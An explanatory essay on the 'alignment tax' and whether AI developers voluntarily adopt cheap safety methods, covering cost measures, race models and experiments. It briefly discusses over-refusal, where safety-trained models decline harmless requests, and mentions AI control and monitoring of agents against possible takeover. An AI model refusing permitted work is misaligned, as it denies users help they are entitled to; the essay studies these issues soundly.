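# Voluntary adoption of AI safety methods and the capability tax

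## The argument that cheap safety methods spread, and how their cost is measured

AI safety methods are techniques that make an AI system less likely to cause harm. They range from changes in how a developer trains the system to filters on its inputs and outputs. Adoption is voluntary when a developer uses such a method in its own training or products without a legal duty to do so. Many safety researchers try to make their methods cheap because they expect developers to adopt cheap methods on their own. They are thinking mainly of frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. The question is whether a safety method spreads once it costs little, or whether its spread depends on something else, such as who benefits from it.

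An imaginary company spends $100 million a year on computing for a coding assistant that sometimes deletes files it shouldn't. A researcher finds that having a second model check each command before it runs would prevent half of these accidents. If the check takes as much computing as the assistant, the company's computing bill doubles, and a rival without the check can undercut it. If better engineering brings the check down to 1% of the assistant's computing, it costs $1 million a year, which may well be less than the company loses when customers find their files gone. Most people would expect the company to install the cheap version and hesitate over the expensive one. If the check instead stopped the assistant from helping its users break into other people's computers, it would still cost $1 million, but most of the gain would be an external benefit, meaning that it goes to people other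 than the developer and its customers. There would then be much less reason to expect the company to install the check unprompted.

### How developers build and run language models

Most of these safety methods apply to large language models, which produce text piece by piece. A developer starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it is good at predicting how passages from an enormous collection of text continue. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program grades its attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jan Leike, who formerly led the safety team at OpenAI, observes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that reinforcement learning has become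 a much bigger part of training since 2022. Leike is a researcher in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference with every request, so a method that adds computation to inference raises the cost of each answer. Many models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer or action, and a longer chain takes more computation.

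### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument for cheap safety methods runs as follows.

1. Between two methods that give equally good models at the same price, a developer prefers the safer one.
2. Where developers leave a known safety method unused, cost is the main obstacle.
3. Research can lower the cost.
4. So research that lowers the cost of a method leads developers to use it.
5. Use of the method lowers the risk from AI.

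Researchers use this argument when they choose what to build. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies whether adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data improves its later behaviour, advises safety researchers to fit their techniques into developers' existing training pipelines. It argues that developers are more likely to implement a technique with a low "safety tax", which it measures by how complicated the technique is to implement and how much general capability the model loses. It recommends its own method on the same grounds, since the method needs no new algorithm or architecture and its effect on general capability appears marginal.

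*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to costly safety methods. The higher the cost, the stronger the incentive to proceed unsafely. Its extreme example is a proposal to build only AI of the 2010 level. Such systems would be safe enough, but the benefits of more capable ones are so large that many developers would build them anyway.

Both works support the claim that companies are more likely to use a safety method when its capability tax is lower. The argument needs the stronger claim that companies will actually use the method once the tax falls to some achievable level. This depends more than it seems to on how strongly companies prefer the safer of two otherwise equal methods. Somebody at the company still has to install and test the method, then do so again for the next model, and a weak preference may not be enough to motivate that work.

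There is also room to doubt that lost capability is the main obstacle to adoption. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists the burdens a laboratory would take on if it alone adopted stricter research norms: disclosure, adversarial verification, documentation, and time spent coordinating reviews of hazardous information. None of these makes a model worse, but the laboratory gets nothing back if its competitors do not follow. The paper proposes that other institutions, such as publication venues and buyers, demand compliance. Research norms differ from methods for training a model, so the parallel is loose, but tests of a model's ability would not detect these burdens.

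The last step, from use to lower risk, can fail even when every developer adopts the method. Some techniques keep a system safe only up to a certain level of capability, a limit that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* treats separately from cost. A developer may also take more risk because each step has become less dangerous, which is called risk compensation. The company with the coding assistant, for example, might install the check and then let the assistant work on files that nobody would have trusted it with before.

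### Christiano's two remedies

The usual name for the cost of safety in this literature is "alignment tax". According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appears in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and used the term for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

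That October, Christiano posted the talk's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). He divides the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that Christiano applies the tax only to alignment. Part of the work on strategy and policy is then to improve society's ability to bear it.

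Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get it paid, which, according to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, can mean persuading individual actors to pay it or helping groups coordinate so that they all pay. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align ahead of the rest, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The corresponding page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appears, adds that for reduction to succeed, the extra cost of the aligned version has to be low enough that developers would be willing to pay it.

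A developer adopts a safety method when its capability tax is no greater than the developer will accept, so reducing the tax and raising that limit work together. Suppose that research cuts a method's tax from 50% extra computing to 20%, but developers would accept only 5%. They still don't adopt it. If public pressure then raises their limit to 25%, they adopt the method, which they would not have done when the tax was 50%. Research on reducing the tax can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't produce any voluntary adoption by itself. The argument for voluntary adoption rests on the stronger assumption that developers already accept some tax and that research can bring a method's tax below their limit.

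LessWrong also describes the two ends of the scale. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce a system's performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. *The case for a negative alignment tax* objects that zero is not the best case, since alignment might make a system more capable. Even a developer who cares nothing for safety would adopt a method with a negative tax, because it makes the model or product better, so the argument would no longer need its first premise.

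### Leike's three taxes

Writers have used "alignment tax" for different quantities, and two narrower terms help distinguish them. The safety tax is everything a developer gives up by using a safety method. It includes the capability tax, which is the ability a model loses because of the method, or the extra computing needed to restore that ability.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Leike wrote while at OpenAI, divides the total cost of alignment into three parts. The performance tax, which corresponds to the capability tax, is the loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline, as when an aligned model does worse on some capability than the pretrained model. The development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained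 model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike guesses that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of this cost does not depend on model size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would take similar effort but a much smaller share of the budget. He puts the delay for GPT-3 at about nine months. The team could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing code and data. Leike warns against extrapolating that improvement, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques. For example, once humans struggle to evaluate a model's work, developers will want AI assistance with the evaluation, and the tools for doing that well did not yet exist when he wrote.

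Yudkowsky's estimate of the delay is far more pessimistic. *Aligning adds time* compares a careful project to build advanced AI with one that cuts every corner, giving both the same ideas and similar computing. He expects the careful project to take longer by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less. He argues mostly by analogy. NASA has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Yudkowsky's estimate of years does not contradict Leike's of months, because Leike describes training an existing chatbot and Yudkowsky describes a future system that must not fail the first time, so the first becoming quick and cheap is weak evidence about the second.

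How much each kind of cost matters depends on what developers are competing over. Before Leike, Kokotajlo (2020) drew a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, into performance, cost and date. In one of his scenarios, a single AI system improves so fast that its owner gains control over the future, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it comes 100 days late. In another, AI takes over the economy over several decades, so being late hardly matters, and the combination of price and performance decides which designs become common.

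Leike thinks that even a company without rivals would have reasons to avoid some safety methods. A weaker model is worth less to customers, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay means lost revenue. Competition adds to the pressure because customers who care about the lost capability can switch to a rival.

### From benchmark points to computing

Researchers usually measure a capability tax by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the same model's score after safety training. If the score falls from 70 to 67, the tax is three points. OpenAI found losses of this kind on some question-answering and translation tests when it trained InstructGPT.

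A loss measured in test points is hard to compare with anything else a company cares about. Three points may be trivial on one test but separate a usable product from a useless one on another. Leike therefore proposes converting the loss into inference compute, which has a price. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to regain the original level of performance on some capability, the tax on that capability is T%.

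One way to use the extra computing is to have the model write several answers and keep the best, which is called best-of-n. If the aligned model must always write two answers to match the original, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. In Leike's other example, the model needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks. For every 100 tasks, it writes one answer to each of 90 and four to each of the other 10, for a total of 130 answers where the original wrote 100. By the definition, that is a tax of 30%. Leike writes 40% because he multiplies four by 10%, which counts the one answer that the original model would have written anyway. In general, using k times the normal computing on a fraction f of equally long tasks gives a tax of f × (k − 1).

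By the same formula, a safety method that greatly increases the computing needed for each action it covers can add little to the total if it covers few actions. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) argues that people who expect rivals to undercut any developer with costly safety measures usually assume a tax on every action. If a developer instead spends 100 times the normal computing on only 0.1% of actions, the total rises by 9.9%, which Gooen rounds to 10%. This works only if the dangerous actions are in that 0.1%. Gooen suggests that some are easy to recognise, such as the tasks involved in developing a frontier model, and that work could be arranged so that the critical steps pass through a small, well-guarded part of the process, much as companies give only a few employees direct access to the bank account.

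Even so, Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. Customers who use models through a programming interface can switch suppliers especially easily. This is a judgement, and he offers no measurement of how customers respond to price. It also assumes that all companies start from roughly equally capable pretrained models. A company with a clear lead could accept the 10% tax and still have the better product.

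The tolerable tax can be very large when no customers are involved. Leike gives the example of using AI systems to do alignment research. If that work would take 1% of the next model's development cost before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. This is tolerable only if the tax on the next generation of models is not much higher, because otherwise the costs compound.

The conversion has other limits. Picking the best answer adds to the cost if a person or a second model has to do it. Extra attempts also help only when the aligned model sometimes succeeds, so if safety training has removed an ability altogether, the tax has no finite value. And because the definition applies to one capability at a time, a single percentage for a whole model depends on which abilities are counted, which the figure alone doesn't show.

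### What a single figure leaves out

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds a loss into its definition of the safety tax, stating that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The survey has evidence of real losses. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. But "inevitably" is too strong. Leike reports that alignment fine-tuning has sometimes raised scores on several benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, concludes from a range of studies that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss. A definition that assumes a loss would also exclude cases where a safety method improves general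 performance, which are the cases in which developers have the strongest reason to adopt it.

General tests can also miss losses. A model may score as well as ever on mathematics and still refuse a chemistry student's homework question. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model or filter declines a harmless request. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) can detect this because it measures how much usefulness responses to harmless requests lose through safety training. The study compares languages, so it has to separate the effects of safety training from weaknesses the model already had, a problem that affects other measurements too. A model may answer badly in some language because it never learned that language well. The study therefore compares the safety-trained model's response with a baseline for the same language, which removes the effect of the earlier weakness.

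A method can also seem to impose little burden because it achieves little safety. One way to address this is to fix the level of safety first and then measure the burden of reaching it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint (Canale, 2026), proposes three measures: the number of failures that a fixed search finds and the developer must correct, the training data or computing needed to reach the target, and the capability lost, which can also be expressed as the amount of training computing it is worth. The preprint then uses the formula B = a × N^α to describe how the burden B changes with model size N. The burden grows more slowly than the model if the exponent α is below 1 and faster if α is above 1, in which case it takes up a growing share of a budget proportional to model size.

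Canale's first estimate comes from public data on text classifiers that researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computing needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would thus need about four times the defensive computing. In a pilot on open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed, though the growth became steeper among the largest models. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate of 0.89 was too uncertain to show whether the exponent was above or below 1. These figures measure effort, not lost capability, and Canale does not claim that they hold for frontier models. They do suggest that the effort needed for safety grows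 at different rates for different risks.

The resources needed to handle a single risk may also change as AI advances. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats this safety tax as a function of how capable the technology is. Some problems, like noisy signals, have a solution that engineers can keep applying with trivial effort, in this case error-correcting codes. Others, like computer security, require new work whenever the technology changes. He expects many real cases to mix the two, with the tax peaking and then settling at a lower permanent level, and guesses that for AI the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, developers could adopt a series of low-tax methods now and still face the decision with the highest tax later.

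### Capability tax and commercial cost

A safety method can also have a commercial cost, which is the revenue or users a developer loses because of the method even though the model's ability is unchanged. If a company asks every user for proof of identity, its model answers just as well, but some people will go to a competitor that does not ask. Making the check faster will not bring all of them back.

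Leike gives image generators as an example. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with fairly conservative safety restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. He counts the restrictions as a performance tax because the product did worse on some uses than it could have. But to the extent that they worked by refusing requests the model could have fulfilled, they left its ability intact, and any users OpenAI lost as a result were a commercial cost.

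If a filter blocks harmless requests because it is inaccurate, a more accurate filter solves the problem, so research on methods with a low capability tax applies directly. But if customers leave because they want what the method prevents, greater accuracy may drive away more of them. Commercial cost is harder to measure than a benchmark score because it requires knowing what customers would have done without the method. A company could find out by randomly assigning customers to the same model with or without a restriction. A comparison between rival products, such as the one between DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, cannot separate the effect of the restrictions from that of other differences between the products.

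### What counts as adoption

Developers can adopt a method to different degrees. A company may announce a method in a research paper or public commitment without using it in any product. It may deploy the method partially, such as on one product, for some customers, on a sample of traffic, or in a weaker form than researchers tested. Or it may deploy the method fully, across its intended uses and at the strength that improved safety in tests.

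The coding assistant from the beginning shows why the degree matters. Suppose the original check doubles the computing for each command, and the company runs it on a randomly chosen 10% of commands. The extra computing falls from 100% to 10%, and the number of accidents prevented falls by the same proportion. Anyone who combined the extra computing from this deployment with the benefit from the researcher's experiment would overestimate the method's benefit per unit of computing tenfold. The company can do better than random choice if it can tell which commands are risky, but then the safety gain depends on that ability as well as on the check.

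A company's reason for adopting a method also matters. A company that installs the check because customers complained about lost files has adopted it voluntarily, but this shows only that it responds to customers. Using a method that brings in no revenue and mostly benefits outsiders would be better evidence that the company prefers safety. Even then, the company may be protecting its reputation or trying to forestall a law.

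## When a developer gains by adopting: models of the decision and of competition

A developer that looks only to its own interests adopts a safety method when the method is worth more to it than the safety tax. Some of that value may be commercial, for example if customers prefer the safer product. For a method that does nothing except make an accident less likely, the condition is:

*reduction in accident probability × the developer's loss from an accident > safety tax*

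For society as a whole, everyone's losses take the place of the developer's.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, and a method would lower the probability of a serious accident during the year by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $10 billion and society $200 billion in all. (All these numbers are invented.) The method is then worth $100 million a year to the developer (1% of $10 billion) and $2 billion a year to society. The developer breaks even if the method costs it 0.5% of its revenue, whereas society breaks even at 10%.

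The capability tax the developer will tolerate may be smaller still, because customers can react strongly to small differences between products. If each 1% of lost performance drives away 8% of revenue, the developer accepts a performance loss of at most 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625%, while society would accept 1.25%. If the loss falls between these two figures, adoption benefits society but costs the developer money. For example, if research cut a method's performance loss from 2% to 0.2%, the method would go from not worth using to saving society far more than it costs, but the developer would still lose $320 million in revenue for a benefit of $100 million.

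The limit of 0.0625% is probably too strict. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a model's score by a point, so neither the developer nor its customers could detect so small a loss, and customers wouldn't leave because of it. When the tax is this low, the work of installing the method probably matters more than the tax. The calculation also counts all the lost revenue as a loss to society, although customers who switch to a rival get much the same service there. But the factor of 20 between the two limits comes entirely from the ratio of the losses, $200 billion to $10 billion, so it stays the same however customers respond. A law that made the developer pay for the whole loss would close the gap only if the developer could pay, and a company of this size would go bankrupt long before it had paid $200 billion.

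### Catastrophes that would hit every developer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when developers race, the prospect of their own enormous losses in a catastrophe that hits everyone can stop being a reason for caution. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe harms both players equally.

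Suppose, to use invented numbers, that whoever deploys first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses an amount D. A player that deploys first can expect 90% of the prize minus 10% of D. If it waits and its rival deploys, it gets no prize and still expects to lose 10% of D. Deploying is therefore better than waiting by 90% of the prize, however large D is. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter developers from racing, and proposes making them liable for the harm or having the winner share the prize.

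The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and run the same risk. If waiting reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, say because the rival would wait too, then 2% of D would count in favour of waiting, and a large enough D would make waiting the better choice. Tan mentions a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint can be stable if the players choose before the race begins and the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The argument is also about when to deploy. A developer that makes its own system safer lowers the chance of catastrophe if it deploys first, so D still counts in favour of a safety method that doesn't make it lose the lead.

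### Risk compensation and the performance boundary

Even if a method meets the adoption condition and every developer uses it, AI may not become safer. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to build the web app, illustrates the problem with a story in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

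The model explains this outcome in four steps.

1. For each level of safety, there is a maximum level of performance that a developer can reach. Accepting more risk lets it build a more capable system, which earns more if no disaster happens.
2. The developer increases performance until the gain from a little more no longer justifies the added risk.
3. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer than before. If developers kept performance where it was, risk would fall.
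4. But developers can now have more performance at a risk they were already willing to accept, so they increase it. Competition strengthens this response because extra performance also helps a developer beat its rivals.

Suppose the coding assistant from the previous section asks for permission before each command and causes an accident in 1% of projects. Letting it work unattended would raise that to 2%, which the company considers too much. A check that halves the number of accidents would bring the rate for unattended work down to 1%. The company adopts the check fully and switches to unattended work. Its customers get a more useful product, but accidents are as common as they were before the check, because its whole benefit went to performance.

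Risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it. Modeling Cooperation gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples, but thinks competition in AI can eliminate the benefit entirely. In some versions of the model, the breakthrough even increases total risk. This result requires restrictive assumptions about how the winner is decided and how the improvement scales, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice.

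The outcome is different for developers at the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If the company already lets its assistant work unattended on everything it can do, it cannot respond to a new safety check by giving the assistant more freedom, so a check that halves accidents has its full effect. As safety gets cheaper, total risk may therefore stay flat at first, while developers use the improvement to raise performance, and fall only once they reach the boundary.

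A small safety improvement therefore does the most good among developers who care little about safety, since they are the ones likely to be at the boundary. Developers who are already somewhat careful may just respond to it by being less careful. This is hard to reconcile with the adoption condition, because developers in the model use the improvement automatically, while a real developer that cares little about safety has almost no reason to use a method with any drawback. The developers most willing to adopt a method are also the ones who can respond by being less careful.

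A safety improvement can also lead researchers to technologies that extend the boundary, in which case some risk compensation returns. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model ignores this possibility. Some developers are also not at the boundary to begin with, such as those that paused work on their strongest models in 2026.

### When safety stays cheap as performance rises

A method that is cheap for today's models may be expensive for tomorrow's. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make this the central variable in a model of competing developers. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

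*performance: p = B × (computing for performance)^β*

*safety: s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)*

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means a probability of 4 in 5. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how much extra computing helps. The exponent θ measures how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. When θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and when θ is negative, it is easier. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers an additional loss.

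Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. Its safety is multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). With θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19%, but with θ = 2 they fall by 29%, because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. The turning point is θ = α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues find that among identical developers, cheaper computing makes the race safer when θ is below this point and more dangerous when it is above.

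When θ is low, developers maintain high safety even if they are evenly matched. This is the best support these models give to the argument for voluntary adoption. In most of them, a close race is dangerous because each side can win by neglecting safety, but developers gain little from doing so if safety measures barely reduce performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low when the market rewards only safe products, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

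However, they think a high θ is probably more likely for AI. Canale's estimates, in which the effort needed for safety grew at different rates for different risks, suggest that θ may also vary by risk. The model also leaves out losses to outsiders. In the model, developers always lose the prize and more in a disaster, so each has its own reason to spend on safety. A low θ would do much less to encourage adoption of a method that mainly protects people outside the industry.

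The model also shows how helping the more cautious developer can backfire. If a government subsidises that developer's computing, the rival falls behind and may cut its safety spending to catch up, and the subsidised developer's own improvement in safety may not make up for the cut. A subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often reduces safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer becomes better than helping its rival once the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. A large enough subsidy to either developer makes disaster very unlikely, since the recipient no longer has to worry about competition.

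These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so they are patterns that have not been proved. In a summary for general readers, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing the price of computing does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, and they would also raise the tax a developer is willing to accept.

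### How much of a safety gain a race takes back

The safety-performance tradeoff model shows that risk compensation can cancel a safety gain, but it does not show how much of the gain developers would give up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates this for an illustrative race among three labs, each of which decides what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main version, each lab spends half its computing on capability research, the race lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The duration and probability come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates.

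Slowing down gives the labs more time for safety research. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must lower cumulative hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the period. If the three labs set one pace together to maximise their joint profits, they accept another month when it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, because a payoff a month later is worth that much less to them. A lab racing on its own requires 8.25 points. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three labs, but each counts only its own, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a lab that delays becomes less likely to win the prize. A common pace would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

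Gan then makes safety research in the model 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, this risk compensation offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

The same holds when Gan requires every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety research from 5% to 25%. Racing labs then use all the rest for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is still about 54%, compared with 4% at the pace that would be best for the labs jointly. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, such an agreement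 can lower risk but does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

Much of the prize's importance comes from the model's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the competition so that labs would spend half their computing on capability research, and the other motives in the model are too weak to explain a race that fast. With a starting probability of 25% instead of 75%, competition for the prize accounts for less than half the gap between racing and a common pace, averaged over two ways of dividing up the gap. Labs in the model also can't choose how much to spend on safety, so the model can show what happens after a safety method is in use, but not whether developers would adopt it.

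### Races with human and language-model players

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did.

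The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

These rules give each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe, even at the 90% maximum. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would get about 7 each on average. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, averaging about 99 units.

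The experiment did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

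The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but in the two fullest statistical models, this tendency was significant only in the one that included each player's first choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Both p-values are for rounds after both players had chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates show a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

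The experiment also leaves open the main question about voluntary adoption. Every participant faced a rival, so there is no group without competition for comparison. The risk fell on the player who took it, whereas much of the risk from AI falls on others. The cost of choosing Safe was also the same for everyone. An experiment that varied this cost and who benefits from safety could test directly whether people choose Safe once the cost is low enough, and whether they choose it less often when others benefit.

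Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human players. In additional races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which matches the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

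These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. The language models differed too much, and a model may not follow the game. When Pham and colleagues checked another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Which developers respond to cost

The race models treat a developer as a single decision-maker. In a real company, safety measures may also depend on employees, outside assessors and governments, who may disagree about what is safe. Buck Shlegeris discusses what this means for methods that sacrifice little usefulness in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published in August 2026. Redwood researches ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. In the model Shlegeris examines, a developer has a limited safety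 budget, the amount of usefulness it can or will give up for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

The model fits what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same values and beliefs about risk as the safety researcher but is under too much pressure to be as careful as both would like. It may, for instance, have a competitor a year behind and believe that letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer wants any method that provides more safety for the same tax, so a lower tax directly increases adoption.

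Cost can also predict adoption when the developer cares much less about the risk. Shlegeris calls this situation "limited political will". Suppose that valuable employees threaten to quit, and the company agrees to safety measures of their choice that together use up to 3% of its computing. The employees want a system that monitors the company's AI agents and a programme of safety tests, but each would use 2%, so they can have only one. If research reduces the computing needed for monitoring to 1%, they can have both. Reducing a method's cost can thus be valuable even when the company already uses the method, because it leaves room in the budget for another.

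The model works poorly when the pressure comes from third parties with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Outside risk assessors, for example, concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience. Cost still matters, but the developer's choice may depend more on whether outsiders can understand a measure and verify that the company uses it. Shlegeris thinks this situation is plausibly more important than the simpler bargain with safety-minded employees.

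In principle, a legal limit on the risk of AI takeover could make developers choose safety measures efficiently even under outside pressure, because they would meet the limit in the least burdensome way that actually reduced risk. Shlegeris doubts this will happen. He expects companies to impose risks so high that a government that recognised them would take much more drastic action. If companies report risks below some legal limit, he expects their risk assessments to be wrong.

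Whether outsiders can test a method affects whether it is worth developing. Shlegeris favours AI control, techniques meant to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if it tries to, partly because outsiders can test these techniques more reliably than they can test whether the model's intentions are good. A somewhat more expensive method that outsiders can test may therefore have a better chance of adoption than a cheap one that only the developer can evaluate.

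The money, computing and staff time that a safety measure requires matter most where safety has the fewest supporters. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines ten employees who worry about misaligned AI at a company that doesn't take the problem seriously. They can install safety measures as long as nobody has a strong reason to stop them. The measures must be cheap, use little computing and create little work for other staff, or the company will reverse them. A monitor that uses almost no computing can still create too much work if engineers must change their tools or respond to its false alarms.

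In this scenario, voluntary adoption depends on the right people working at the company and having the freedom to act, even if the company as a whole doesn't prefer safety. As of 2026, Shlegeris still considers it reasonably likely that a few employees using techniques that require little sacrifice from the company will be an important source of risk reduction. But he has become less enthusiastic about the approach and puts relatively more weight on getting companies to accept larger sacrifices.

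### Whether reckless developers pull ahead

If adoption is voluntary, cautious developers will adopt more safety methods than reckless ones. Critics of relying on technical research argue that this could make matters worse. They argue that the methods slow cautious developers down, while reckless ones attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, until the most dangerous developers have the most capable systems. On this view, safety research without regulation mainly holds back the companies people would most want in the lead.

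The objection depends on how large the tax is. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in revenue has a more cautious rival of the same size, which counts $100 billion of society's $200 billion loss as its own. The cautious developer accepts a performance loss of up to 0.625%, ten times the first developer's limit of 0.0625%. If a method reduces performance by 2%, neither uses it. If research lowers that loss to 0.4%, only the cautious developer uses the method, and it loses 3.2% of its revenue. If further research lowers the loss to 0.05%, both use it and neither gains an advantage. Research can therefore put the cautious developer at a disadvantage and later remove that disadvantage. The objection applies to methods whose tax falls between the two developers' limits.

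How much a developer loses by adopting a safety method also depends on whether the handicap grows. A single loss of 3.2% leaves the developer nearly as large as its rival. If it loses 3.2% every year because it has less to invest, it will be about 15% smaller after five years. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for a real safety method.

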